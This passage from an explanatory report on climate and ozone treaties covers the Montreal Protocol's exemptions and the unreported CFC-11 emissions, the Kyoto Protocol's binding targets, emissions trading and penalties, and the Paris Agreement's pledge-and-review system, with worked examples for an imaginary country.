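Members could exempt CFC uses from the zero limit if they agreed that the uses were essential. The best-known example is asthma inhalers, which used CFCs as a propellant until manufacturers had safe alternatives. Industrialised countries may use HCFCs at 0.5% of their baseline until 2030, but only to service old cooling equipment. Under the Kigali Amendment, some very hot countries may delay their first HFC limits by four years. IIR's *Looking back on 2025* reports that no country had made full use of this option by the end of 2025.

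A far larger exemption covers feedstock, the chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. Article 1 excludes feedstock from the definition of production, so the limits do not apply to it. The exemption was based on the expectation that only about 0.5% of feedstock would escape into the air and that its use would decline (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026).

Both assumptions turned out to be wrong. Reported feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% of it now escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), which summarises the research findings. At current rates, this could delay ozone recovery over the middle latitudes by around seven years. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that members discussed feedstock in November 2025 but could not agree on what to do. The exemption is part of a definition, so removing it would probably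 take an amendment, which each country could refuse.

### Reporting and non-compliance

Members report their production, imports and exports every year under Article 7. Article 8 required them to create a procedure for countries that miss their limits, and they adopted the final version in 1992. A country can report its own failure, and other members or the secretariat can raise a case. A committee of ten members then reviews the case and makes recommendations to the full meeting of members. The possible responses range from help and warnings to suspending the country's rights under the protocol, including its access to funding.

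Russia was the hardest early case. In 1995 it told the other members it could not stop using CFCs by 1996. They supported continued international aid for its phase-out, but asked for regular reports and restricted its exports of the controlled substances. Russian production ended in 2000, several years late. Members have handled most later cases in much the same way, by agreeing a plan with the country and checking its progress. They adopted nine decisions under the procedure in November 2025.

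This works for countries that report a problem or whose figures show one. It's much less useful if someone produces a banned chemical and leaves it out of the figures.

### The unreported CFC-11

By 2010 all countries were supposed to have stopped producing CFC-11, which manufacturers had used mainly to make insulating foam. Reported production was close to zero. Old foam and equipment still leaked the gas, but these emissions should have declined each year.

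*An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) used measurements from remote stations around the world to show that the gas's concentration fell only about half as fast after 2012 as in the previous decade. The slowdown implied that annual emissions had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes, or 25%. Leaks from old products were unlikely to have grown by so much, so the team concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again. Differences between the hemispheres, and the mix of pollutants in air reaching Hawaii, suggested that the new emissions came from eastern Asia.

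*Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) narrowed down the location using frequent measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. It matched spikes in CFC-11 with models of where the wind had come from. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly in the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. EIA's investigators had meanwhile contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, and 18 of them admitted to using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

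China inspected foam factories and prosecuted some of those responsible. Global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the rise. According to Axios' *UN report* (2023), the UN's next assessment found that the decline had put ozone recovery back on course.

The protocol's members responded to the episode mostly by asking the panels for more information, and did not formally find China in breach. Publicity and China's own enforcement seem to have contributed most to resolving it. The discovery depended on scientists whose measurements were not part of the reporting system. The emissions detected by the stations in South Korea and Japan could account for only about 40 to 60% of the global rise. Nobody has established where the rest came from, because large parts of the world had no station close enough to detect it.

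Monitoring coverage may now be getting worse. In September 2026 WMO, the UN's weather agency, warned that the network for tracking ozone recovery was shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Two months later members discussed adding stations in regions with few of them, especially in the Global South, but adopted no decision. They faced a similar discrepancy with HFC-23, a strong greenhouse gas that factories release as a by-product. Emissions estimated from measurements are much higher than those countries report. Members encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily and requested further analysis.

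### How much difference the protocol made

Members have phased out about 99.5% of the ozone-depleting substances that the protocol controls. *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?* (Newman et al., 2009) simulates a world in which production of these substances kept growing by 3% a year, using a model that links the chemistry of the atmosphere to its temperature and winds. In the simulation, the world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. The ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn more than doubled in northern mid-latitudes in summer.

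The atmosphere has been recovering slowly. The UN's 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. According to NOAA, the evidence that total ozone had already begun to recover outside the Antarctic was limited, and the assessment gave it low confidence. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) notes that the executive summary of the next edition is out and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

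The size of the ozone hole in any one year is poor evidence of whether the Protocol is working. According to NOAA (2026), the 2025 hole was small and short-lived, but unusual weather made the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. Paul Newman, who led the modelling study, said it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances were still at their 2000 peak.

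It is harder to tell how much of the improvement the treaty caused. The simulation compares the real world with one in which no government restricts CFCs, but the United States had already banned most CFC aerosols and was likely to regulate further without a treaty. The 2022 assessment's estimate that the decline in these substances will avoid 0.5 to 1°C of warming by mid-century has the same problem, because its comparison assumes uncontrolled growth of 3 to 3.5% a year. Both figures measure the gain from all controls on CFCs, so the protocol's own contribution must be smaller.

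Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*, argued that the protocol's effect was much smaller, at least at first. They studied how far countries cut CFC emissions between 1986 and 1989, before the protocol required any reduction. The cuts were consistent with each country acting in its own interest, and richer countries generally cut more. On this reading, the 1987 protocol mostly formalized reductions that governments were already prepared to make.

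Most of the period their evidence covers came after governments had agreed on the limits. Companies may have cut early because they expected the restrictions, which would make some of the reductions an effect of the treaty. The evidence also ends before the London meeting, so it can't show whether countries would have gone to zero on their own. DuPont decided in 1988 to stop making CFCs, which suggests that some producers would have gone further than the 1987 limits anyway. National interest is a weaker explanation for the phase-out in developing countries, where governments accepted binding limits after others had agreed to pay the extra costs.

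## How Kyoto set binding national targets and lost participants

Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in May 1992. Like the ozone treaties, it began with general duties and left limits for later. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 then gave each industrialised country a numerical target for its greenhouse gas emissions. But the United States never ratified the protocol, Canada ratified it and then left, and Japan and Russia refused new targets for the period after 2012.

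### What the 1992 convention required

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (United Nations, 1992) requires every member to compile a national inventory of its emissions and to publish a programme for dealing with climate change. Both duties are procedural. The countries in Annex I, which lists the industrialised states and the former communist states of Europe, must also adopt policies to limit their emissions, and report on them "with the aim of returning" emissions to 1990 levels.

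The 1990 level is therefore only an aim, stated in a clause about reporting. The date is in a different clause, under which a return to earlier levels by the end of the decade "would contribute" to the convention's objective. A country could have emitted well above 1990 levels in 2000 without breaking the treaty, provided it had adopted some policies and reported on them.

The convention did contain one useful procedural duty, which required the conference of the parties to review at its first meeting whether the industrialised countries' commitments were adequate, and then take "appropriate action". The climate negotiators put this duty in the treaty itself, whereas the ozone negotiators had left theirs to a separate resolution. A law textbook chapter by Wold, Hunter and Powers (2013), in *The Kyoto Protocol*, treats this review as critical to what followed.

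### The Berlin Mandate

The conference first met in Berlin in the spring of 1995. By then, according to Wold and colleagues, holding emissions at 1990 levels clearly would not stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, and few industrialised countries were likely to manage even that. The conference concluded that the existing commitments were "not adequate". In a decision known as the Berlin Mandate, it opened negotiations on numerical limits for Annex I countries, due to finish at its third meeting in 1997.

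The same decision ruled out any new commitments for developing countries. This followed from the convention, which attributes the largest share of past and current emissions to developed countries and states that they should take the lead. But it also meant that negotiators could not offer developing countries the same kind of limit with a ten-year delay, as the Montreal Protocol had done.

The United States at first refused to support any target. It changed its position in July 1996, after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, had reported a "discernible human influence" on the climate. *Global Climate Change*, a briefing for the US Congress (Morrissey, 1996), reports that American negotiators now wanted legally binding targets for some point between 2010 and 2020. They rejected policies common to all countries, such as energy taxes and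 fuel-efficiency standards, and wanted each country to choose its own means, including trading emissions with other countries. A ministerial declaration adopted most of this position, but Russia and the oil exporters' group OPEC objected to it.

Wold and colleagues list what the main parties proposed just before the Kyoto conference. The final targets were as follows, all compared with 1990.

| Party | Proposal before Kyoto | Target for 2008–2012 |
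|---|---|---|
| European Union | 15% cut by 2010 | 8% cut |
| United States | No change by 2008–2012 | 7% cut |
| Japan | Cut of 0 to 5% by 2008–2012 | 6% cut |
| Russia | No change by 2010 | No change |

The average cut for industrialised countries was about 5%. The American government had accepted a much stricter target than it had proposed, although it was already doubtful whether the Senate would agree to any target.

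### The US Senate's conditions

An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. On 25 July 1997, more than four months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0. It advised the president not to sign any agreement that would set new limits for industrialised countries unless developing countries also accepted "new specific scheduled commitments" within the same compliance period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

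The resolution had no legal force, but the unanimous vote left little doubt about the Senate's position. Its condition on developing countries contradicted the Berlin Mandate. Developing countries' commitments could have been weaker than those of industrialised countries, such as a cap on emissions growth. A ten-year delay like the Montreal Protocol's would probably not have met the condition, because their limits would have started in a later period.

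Morrissey reported in 1996 that many members of Congress already disliked the difference in duties and feared that it would put American companies at a disadvantage. Industry groups then ran a $13 million advertising campaign against the treaty with the slogan "It's not global, and it won't work."

The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The exemption for developing countries clearly made ratification harder. Including those countries might still not have won the Senate's approval, because senators who mainly objected to the cost could have relied on the second condition.

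### How a national target worked

Kyoto set a total for five years and not a limit for each year. The protocol text published by the United Nations (1997) calculates a country's allowed emissions, called its assigned amount, like this:

assigned amount = base-year emissions × target percentage × 5

The base year was normally 1990. The total covered six greenhouse gases, which governments converted into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

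Suppose Norland, the imaginary country from earlier, emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and has a target of 92% of that level, an 8% cut. Its assigned amount for the five years from 2008 to 2012 is 100 × 0.92 × 5, or 460 million tonnes. It can emit 100 million tonnes in a cold year and 84 million in a mild one, as long as the five-year total stays within 460 million.

Now suppose Norland emits an average of 97 million tonnes a year, or 485 million in all. That is 25 million tonnes over its limit, but Norland can buy allowances from another country with a target. The protocol adds the purchase to the buyer's assigned amount and subtracts it from the seller's. If Norland buys 25 million tonnes, its limit rises to 485 million and it complies, having cut its own emissions by only 3%.

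The effect on the atmosphere depends on why the seller has tonnes to spare. If it cut its emissions in order to sell, the trade moves the cut to a cheaper place. But suppose the seller is a former communist country that also emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and has a target of 100%. Its industry collapsed in the early 1990s, and it now emits 65 million tonnes a year. It has an assigned amount of 500 million tonnes, uses 325 million, and has 175 million to spare without any climate policy. Selling 25 million of these lets Norland emit more without the seller emitting any less.

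Critics call this kind of surplus "hot air". *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol* (Morel and Shishlov, 2014) shows that most of the reductions behind it took place before 1997. Russia's target of stabilisation, cited in *Hot Air Trading under the Kyoto Protocol* (Woerdman, 2005), was therefore very generous. The negotiators knew about these earlier reductions and expected the United States to buy much of the surplus.

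The protocol had other ways to lower the cost of a target:

- The Clean Development Mechanism let industrialised countries earn credits by paying for emission cuts in developing countries. These countries had no assigned amount to subtract the credits from, so each credit increased total allowed emissions. A project was supposed to count only if the cuts would not have happened without it.
- A group of countries could pool their targets, as the European Union did, and share out the total among themselves. If the group missed its total, each member became responsible for its own share.
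- Countries where land clearing and forestry had been a net source of emissions in 1990 could count those emissions in their base year. Morel and Shishlov calculate that this raised Australia's base-year emissions by 31.6%.

Each country also had to set up a national system for estimating its emissions, and expert teams reviewed the estimates. Trading required reasonably reliable figures, and Morel and Shishlov consider this reporting one of the protocol's most useful products.

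### Why Russia could decide the protocol's fate

The protocol could enter into force only after at least 55 members of the convention had ratified it, including Annex I countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United Nations published a table of these emissions with the protocol so that everyone would use the same figures.

The United States accounted for about 36% of the total, which left about 64% among the other Annex I countries. Russia accounted for a little over 17%. If both stayed out, the rest could reach only about 47%, so the American refusal gave Russia a veto. The EU's member states, Japan and Canada all ratified in 2002, then waited nearly two years for Russia to do the same.

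Russia used this position. At talks in Marrakesh in 2001, other governments nearly doubled the credit it could claim for managing its forests. In May 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin linked that agreement to progress on Kyoto. Russia ratified the protocol on 18 November 2004, and it entered into force ninety days later, on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption and nearly thirteen years after the adoption of the convention.

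Kyoto's threshold gave governments little protection against competitors that stayed out, because the protocol could take effect without the United States, the largest Annex I emitter. But a stricter threshold might have ended the protocol, because a two-thirds rule like the Montreal Protocol's, applied to Annex I emissions, would have let the United States block it alone.

### The penalty and how to avoid it

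Governments settled the compliance rules at Marrakesh and formally adopted them in 2005. After the final review of emissions figures, a country over its limit had 100 days to buy the missing allowances. If it was still over, a compliance committee would deduct 1.3 tonnes from its next assigned amount for each excess tonne. The country would also have to submit a plan for returning to compliance and would lose the right to sell allowances.

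If Norland had failed to buy its missing 25 million tonnes, it would have lost that amount plus 30%, or 32.5 million tonnes, from its allowance for the next period. An allowance of 400 million tonnes would have fallen to 367.5 million.

But Norland would have helped to negotiate its own next allowance, so it could have held out for 432.5 million tonnes and cancelled the penalty in advance. It could also have refused a target for the next period, leaving nothing to deduct from. The ban on selling allowances would hardly have mattered to a country that was short of them. The penalty's legal force was also doubtful, because the protocol required an amendment for any compliance procedure with binding consequences, and the members had adopted their procedure by ordinary decision.

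A country could also leave. Once the protocol had been in force for three years, any member could withdraw with a year's notice.

Canada had ratified in December 2002 with a target of cutting emissions by 6%, but its emissions rose. Point Carbon (2012), a market analysis firm, estimated the total surplus of allowances at 12,637 million tonnes with Canada included and 13,127 million without it. The difference implies that Canada was about 490 million tonnes short. The penalty for that shortfall would have been about 637 million tonnes.

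Canada gave notice in December 2011, and its withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the period ended. The environment minister, Peter Kent, argued that the protocol could not work without the United States and China, and that compliance would mean sending about C$14 billion to other countries. Divided by Point Carbon's estimate of the shortfall, that is roughly C$29 a tonne. The true cost might well have been lower, since Point Carbon found a surplus about a thousand times larger than expected demand.

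Canada had already said it would not accept a target for the next period, so the penalty could not have hurt it much even if it had stayed. Leaving mainly spared it from being formally in breach. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, Kyoto had no trade restrictions for other members to impose, and Canada remained a full member of the 1992 convention.

Morel and Shishlov conclude that Kyoto's binding nature was "rather limited and virtual in practice". That may be slightly too harsh. Several countries that exceeded their limits bought allowances, which they would have had little reason to do without a legal target. The system seems to have worked for governments that wanted to comply and could do so at a modest price.

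### The Doha Amendment

Kyoto's targets covered only 2008 to 2012, so each new period needed new targets. The UNFCCC secretariat's *Possible features of a protocol or another legal instrument* (1996) had described the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure to the negotiators as one option. They chose amendments instead, and no country's target could change without its written consent.

Members adopted the second set of targets in Doha on 8 December 2012, three weeks before the first period ended. The UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol Reference Manual for the second commitment period* (2017) gives the new period as 2013 to 2020. Thirty-seven countries agreed to targets, including the 27 EU members, Australia, Norway and Switzerland. Japan and Russia did not, and the United States and Canada were no longer involved.

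The amendment needed acceptance by three-quarters of the protocol's members, or 144 countries. Most of these had to be countries with no target, for which ratification was rarely urgent. In December 2019, with one year of the period left, Carbon Market Watch's *Empty Targets* (2019) noted that the amendment was still not in force. Nigeria's acceptance met the threshold in October 2020, and the amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it was meant to cover. By comparison, the London adjustments to the ozone limits took about eight months to enter into force.

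Countries could apply the new targets in the meantime, and the EU had already passed its own law for a 20% cut by 2020, so the delay probably made little difference to European emissions. That also suggests the amendment required little beyond what its main participants had already decided to do.

Negotiators at Doha also had to deal with "hot air", the surplus allowances left over from the first period. According to Carbon Market Watch's *Bursting Kyoto's Hot Air Bubble* (2012), countries with new targets could use their own surplus, but could buy surplus from others only up to 2% of the allowances they had received for the first period. For Norland, that limit would be 9.2 million tonnes. New targets were also supposed to be strict enough to avoid creating more surplus. In 2019, Carbon Market Watch counted 14.1 billion tonnes of surplus from the first period and expected the second to add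 about 1.7 billion.

By the time the amendment took effect, governments had already adopted the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which each country sets its own target.

### Did Kyoto reduce emissions?

All 36 countries that had targets and stayed in the protocol complied for 2008 to 2012. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016, *Climate Policy*) shows this by comparing each country's final emissions figures with its assigned amount and its trades. Nine countries emitted more than their targets allowed and covered the excess with allowances and credits. Their combined excess was about 1% of the whole group's average annual limit.

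Together, the 36 countries stayed below their combined limit by an average of 2.4 billion tonnes a year. Shishlov and colleagues estimate that hot air accounted for 2.2 billion tonnes of this, so the group would have narrowly complied without it. The Clean Development Mechanism supplied another 0.3 billion tonnes a year in credits, which the group as a whole did not need.

According to the 2014 analysis, the whole group would still have met its combined target if the United States and Canada had taken part, mainly because of hot air. If the negotiators had removed the hot air and kept both countries in, the group would have been about 1.2 billion tonnes a year over its limit, and governments would have had to make real additional cuts. The financial crisis also helped. Annual emissions in developed countries fell by 1.5 billion tonnes between 2007 and 2009, a drop no one had planned for in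 1997.

These figures measure only compliance. Researchers who tried to estimate what the same countries would have emitted without the protocol have reached different answers.

Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, compared 40 countries, some with Kyoto targets and some without, from 1995 to 2007. Because countries that accept climate targets may differ from others in ways that also affect their emissions, Aichele and Felbermayr used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would commit to Kyoto. Governments that join one treaty are more likely to join another, but joining a criminal court should not change a country's emissions.

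They found that a Kyoto commitment reduced domestic emissions by about 7% but did not reduce the carbon footprint, which also counts emissions from producing imported goods and leaves out those from exports. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015), the same economists studied trade between pairs of countries and found that commitments raised the carbon contained in imports from countries without targets by about 8%. If these estimates are right, some of the apparent cuts came from moving production abroad.

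Almer and Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, used synthetic control to estimate the protocol's effect on emissions. They compared each country that had a target with a weighted mix of countries and US states that had none, choosing the weights so that the mix's earlier emissions matched the country's. They attributed any later gap to the protocol, and found very little evidence that it had reduced emissions among the major emitters.

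Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto Protocol: Empirical Evidence of a Hidden Success*, used a generalised version of the method, which estimates the effect for all the participating countries together. Maamoun estimated that their emissions were about 7% below the level expected without Kyoto.

The last two results conflict less than they appear to. An effect of 7% is easy to miss in a single country, where a warm winter or a recession can change emissions by several per cent, but it may show up in an average over many countries. That average can also fall because emissions drop in smaller countries, even if they hardly change in the largest emitters. Almer and Winkler also measured carbon dioxide alone, while Maamoun measured greenhouse gases together.

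Comparison countries are another source of disagreement. If Kyoto caused factories to move from countries with targets to countries without them, it raised emissions in the comparison group and would look more effective than it was. Studies of domestic emissions can't easily correct for this. Aichele and Felbermayr's footprint figures include imports, but their data end in 2007, before the first period began, so they can only reflect what governments and companies did in anticipation.

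Most of this evidence fits a modest reduction in domestic emissions, partly offset by imports. The effect on global emissions was even smaller, because the countries that kept their targets produced only 24% of the world's greenhouse gases in 2010. Even if the full 7% reduction was real and no emissions moved abroad, Kyoto would have lowered global emissions by a little under 2%.

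## How Paris replaced targets with pledges and review

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015 under the same 1992 convention as Kyoto. Every party must choose and submit a target for its own emissions and report on its progress, but the treaty does not expressly oblige it to meet that target. This system, known as pledge and review, brought back the large emitters that had refused or abandoned Kyoto's targets, although the United States has since left the agreement twice.

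### From Copenhagen to Paris

Governments met in Copenhagen in December 2009 to agree on what would follow Kyoto's first targets. The United States would not accept limits unless China did, and China and India refused internationally binding limits. On the last night, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a short political document, the Copenhagen Accord, which let each country set its own target for 2020. Several governments, including Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela, objected to the way a small group had drafted it. Because the conference works by consensus, it only "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it.

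Many people at the time saw this as a failure. But more than 80 countries filed pledges over the following year, including the United States, China and India. In 2010 governments brought these pledges into a formal UN decision.

In Durban in 2011, governments agreed to negotiate a new treaty by 2015 that would be "applicable to all Parties". This dropped the Berlin Mandate's exemption for developing countries. Two years later, governments invited every country to announce its intended contribution before the Paris meeting. Presidents Obama and Xi announced the American and Chinese targets together in November 2014, and more than 180 countries had followed by the end of the Paris conference. Negotiators in Paris hardly discussed the size of anyone's target.

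The US Senate was still very unlikely to give Obama the two-thirds vote needed for a treaty, but he could join on his own authority if the agreement added no binding emissions target to existing American law. Self-set targets also suited China and India. The agreement needed 55 parties with 55% of world emissions to enter into force, and it reached both figures in less than eleven months, compared with more than seven years for Kyoto. It eventually had 195 parties, leaving out only Iran, Libya and Yemen.

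### "Shall", "should" and "will"

In treaties, "shall" normally creates a legal duty and "should" a recommendation. "Will" is less clear, and negotiators often choose it for that reason. The Paris Agreement's main provisions on emissions use all three.

| Article | Wording | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | Each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive pledges "that it intends to achieve" | Procedural |
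| 4.2 | Parties "shall pursue domestic mitigation measures", with the aim of achieving their pledges | General duty |
| 4.3 | Each new pledge "will represent a progression" and reflect the "highest possible ambition" | Disputed |
| 4.4 | Developed countries "should" take the lead with absolute targets for their whole economies | Recommendation |
| 4.9 | Each party "shall communicate" a pledge every five years | Procedural |
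| 13.7 | Each party "shall regularly provide" an emissions inventory and information on its progress | Procedural |

The treaty calls a pledge a "nationally determined contribution". Under the first entry in the table, a party must intend to achieve its contribution but has no duty to achieve it. The second entry requires action but specifies no measure or quantity, much like the duty to take "appropriate measures" in the ozone convention.

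Article 4.4 nearly created a stronger duty. The final draft, which the French hosts circulated on the last afternoon, said developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets. American officials told the hosts that the United States couldn't accept this, because a legal duty to have such a target might have required a Senate vote. After a long delay, a UN official read out a list of technical corrections that included changing "shall" to "should". The conference adopted the agreement minutes later.

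### One five-year cycle

Suppose Norland, the imaginary country from earlier, emitted 80 million tonnes in 2019 and pledged to cut this by 30%, to 56 million, by 2030. Norland chose the percentage and the base year itself. It could also have made part of the cut conditional on foreign aid, as many developing countries do.

Every two years, Norland reports its emissions and its progress. Experts check the report, and other governments can question Norland about it at a public session. The experts are not allowed to judge whether 30% is enough.

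Every five years, governments assess their collective progress in a global stocktake, which does not grade individual countries. The first one ended in Dubai in 2023 with a call to move away from fossil fuels. Norland must take the result into account in its next pledge, which was due in 2025. If it promises a 35% cut by 2035, its target falls from 56 to 52 million tonnes, which counts as progression.

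But suppose Norland's existing policies would have brought its emissions down to 50 million tonnes anyway. Its new pledge, though stricter than the old one, then requires nothing beyond those policies. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) allows for such cases by replacing any target weaker than a country's current policies with the emissions those policies are projected to produce.

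Suppose instead that Norland emits 68 million tonnes in 2030, 12 million more than it promised. Kyoto's rules would have deducted 15.6 million tonnes from its next allowance. Paris has no allowances, and Norland only has to report the miss.

A compliance committee of twelve experts oversees the system. It can open a case on its own initiative if a party fails to file a pledge or a required report, or skips its questioning session. It can then talk to the government, help it find support, recommend a plan and publish a finding that the party has not complied. The agreement describes the committee as "non-adversarial and non-punitive", and the committee's rules bar it from considering the content of a pledge, so it cannot act against a country for filing a trivial one.

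Most parties have submitted their first progress reports, which were due at the end of 2024. A draft from the latest climate conference, the COP31 Presidency's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), counts 140 of them. Experts had reviewed 112, and 80 parties were going through the questioning. The poorest countries and small island states may report at their own discretion, so not every missing report is a breach.

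### Who met the 2025 deadline

The next pledges, with targets for 2035, were due by 10 February 2025, nine months before that November's conference. Only 13 of the 195 parties met the deadline.

| Date | Parties that had filed a new pledge |
|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | 13 |
| 30 September 2025 | 64 |
| 9 November 2025 | 113 |
| 31 August 2026 | 154 |
| 18 November 2026 | 167 |

The jump in late 2025 is partly due to how the secretariat counts parties. UNFCCC's *Nationally Determined Contributions Synthesis Report* (2025) lists 49 parties that filed in those weeks, and 28 of them were the European Union and its member states, which share one pledge.

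The 64 pledges behind the September figure covered only about 30% of world emissions, according to UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025). Health Policy Watch's *World on Track for 2.8C Warming as Paris Agreement Overshoot Now Inevitable* gives 63% for almost the same number of parties, because it includes targets that governments had announced but not yet filed.

Nearly every government eventually submitted the pledge the treaty requires, but most did so late. The exact deadline comes from a conference decision, not the treaty, and governments that missed it faced no consequences. Late pledges still do some damage, because other governments can't take them into account when they set their own.

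### Have the pledges become stricter?

UNEP's annual Emissions Gap Report estimates how much the world would warm by 2100 if governments kept their pledges, and how much if they only continued their current policies. *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) and Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) give the figures for the last three editions.

| Edition | If governments keep their pledges | If current policies continue |
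|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

The 2025 edition showed an apparent improvement of 0.3°C, but UNEP attributed 0.1°C of this to changes in its method and expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C. It concluded that the new pledges had "barely moved the needle". One of the authors attributed the worse result in 2026 to the withdrawal and to higher estimates of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

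The improvement is larger over a longer period. UNEP projected 3 to 3.5°C of warming when governments adopted the agreement, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. Some governments claim a larger improvement. The draft decision of November 2026 credits "collective progress" with a fall from over 4°C "according to some projections" to about 2.6°C. That compares an estimate from before the agreement with one that assumes every government will keep its promises.

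Most of the progress also came some time ago. Climate Action Tracker, an independent group that rates national policies, finds that climate action has "essentially stalled for five consecutive years". In its latest update, the 2030 and 2035 targets would lead to 2.6°C of warming, the same as a year earlier, even though many more countries had since filed their 2035 targets. Current policies would lead to 2.7°C, the same as in 2021.

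The UN climate secretariat's reports project emissions rather than temperature. In November 2025 it projected that emissions in 2035 would be 12% below their 2019 level. A year later, with pledges from 154 parties, it projected a cut of 6%, or 9% if poorer countries received the support their pledges depended on. According to the Straits Times' *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what’s needed* (2026), the secretariat had to model many missing pledges for the earlier projection and still counted the United States. So the figure fell because the earlier estimate was too optimistic, not because governments weakened their targets. Limiting warming to 1.5°C would take a cut of about 60%, and staying below 2°C would take 37%.

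UNEP's estimate for the same pledges is a much larger cut, 11 to 15%, but it is measured from 2025, when emissions were higher than in 2019. Measured from the secretariat's 2019 figure, UNEP's cut is roughly 6 to 11%, which agrees fairly well with the secretariat's estimate. *The new NDCs for 2035*, a separate analysis by the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, also finds a cut of 8 to 12%, depending on the conditional parts of the pledges.

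The clearest measure of tightening compares the same countries' successive pledges. For the 64 parties that had filed by September 2025, the secretariat expected 2035 emissions to be 6% below the level those parties had earlier pledged for 2030. This is the progression Article 4.3 calls for, but it amounts to little more than 1% a year. By then only 13 countries, with less than 1% of world emissions between them, had strengthened their 2030 targets, according to *UNEP*, a Carbon Brief article on the 2025 report.

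UNEP's projection falls to about 2.1°C when it also includes governments' net-zero targets. Most governments have set these for 2050 or later, long after nearly everyone who made the promises will have left office.

### Policies and cheaper technology

A pledge is only a statement of what a government plans to do. Emissions depend on policies, prices and economic growth, which may all have little to do with the treaty.

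Emissions have grown more slowly since the agreement. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which covers the newest gap report, puts average growth at 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8% a year since 2016. The 2025 total of 58.4 billion tonnes was slightly below the 2024 total, but the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the figures, so it is not clear that emissions have started to fall.

Cheaper technology probably explains much of the slowdown. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) reports that UNEP found renewable capacity has grown three times faster than people expected in 2015, and solar power seven times faster. German subsidies and Chinese factories had already pushed down the price of solar panels before Paris. A government that builds solar farms because they are cheap will meet its pledge more easily, even though it did not build them because of the pledge.

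Many climate policies also cut emissions, according to a UNEP review of more than 220 of them. Some of those governments may have acted because of their pledges, and the Paris Agreement may have persuaded investors that demand for clean energy would last. Either possibility is very hard to test because almost every country joined the agreement, so researchers lack an obvious comparison group like the one they had for Kyoto.

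The UN secretariat cites a pre-Paris projection that emissions would rise by 20 to 48% by 2035. It took this range from modelling scenarios with little or no climate policy. The difference between that projection and today's pledges therefore includes the effect of everything that has reduced expected emissions, such as solar power, and can't be used to estimate what the agreement achieved.

Governments' statements about the stocktake are also weak evidence. According to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026), 90% of parties said the first stocktake had informed their pledges. The treaty requires them to take it into account, so they had a strong reason to say it had.

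### The 2025 advisory opinion

In 2023 the UN General Assembly, led by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu, asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires states to do about climate change. The court's unanimous advisory opinion of 23 July 2025 does not bind states, but it is the most authoritative reading of the Paris Agreement so far.

The court held that countries have limited discretion over the content of their pledges, rejecting several large emitters' argument that it was entirely up to them. Each pledge must reflect the country's highest possible ambition, successive pledges must become more demanding, and all countries' pledges together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The court therefore read Article 4.3 as more than an expectation, despite the word "will". Each country's obligations still vary with its past emissions and level of development.

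It also distinguished two kinds of duty. The first is to file a pledge, and a party that fails to file is in breach. The second, to pursue measures at home, is a duty of conduct, which requires a serious effort with the means available. If Norland misses its target despite such an effort, it has not broken the treaty. If it adopts no credible policies, it probably has, and other states could then claim that it must end the breach and, in some cases, pay compensation.

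The court added that states have a similar duty under customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. A country that leaves the climate treaties therefore still has to prevent significant harm to the climate, and it may find it harder to show that it is.

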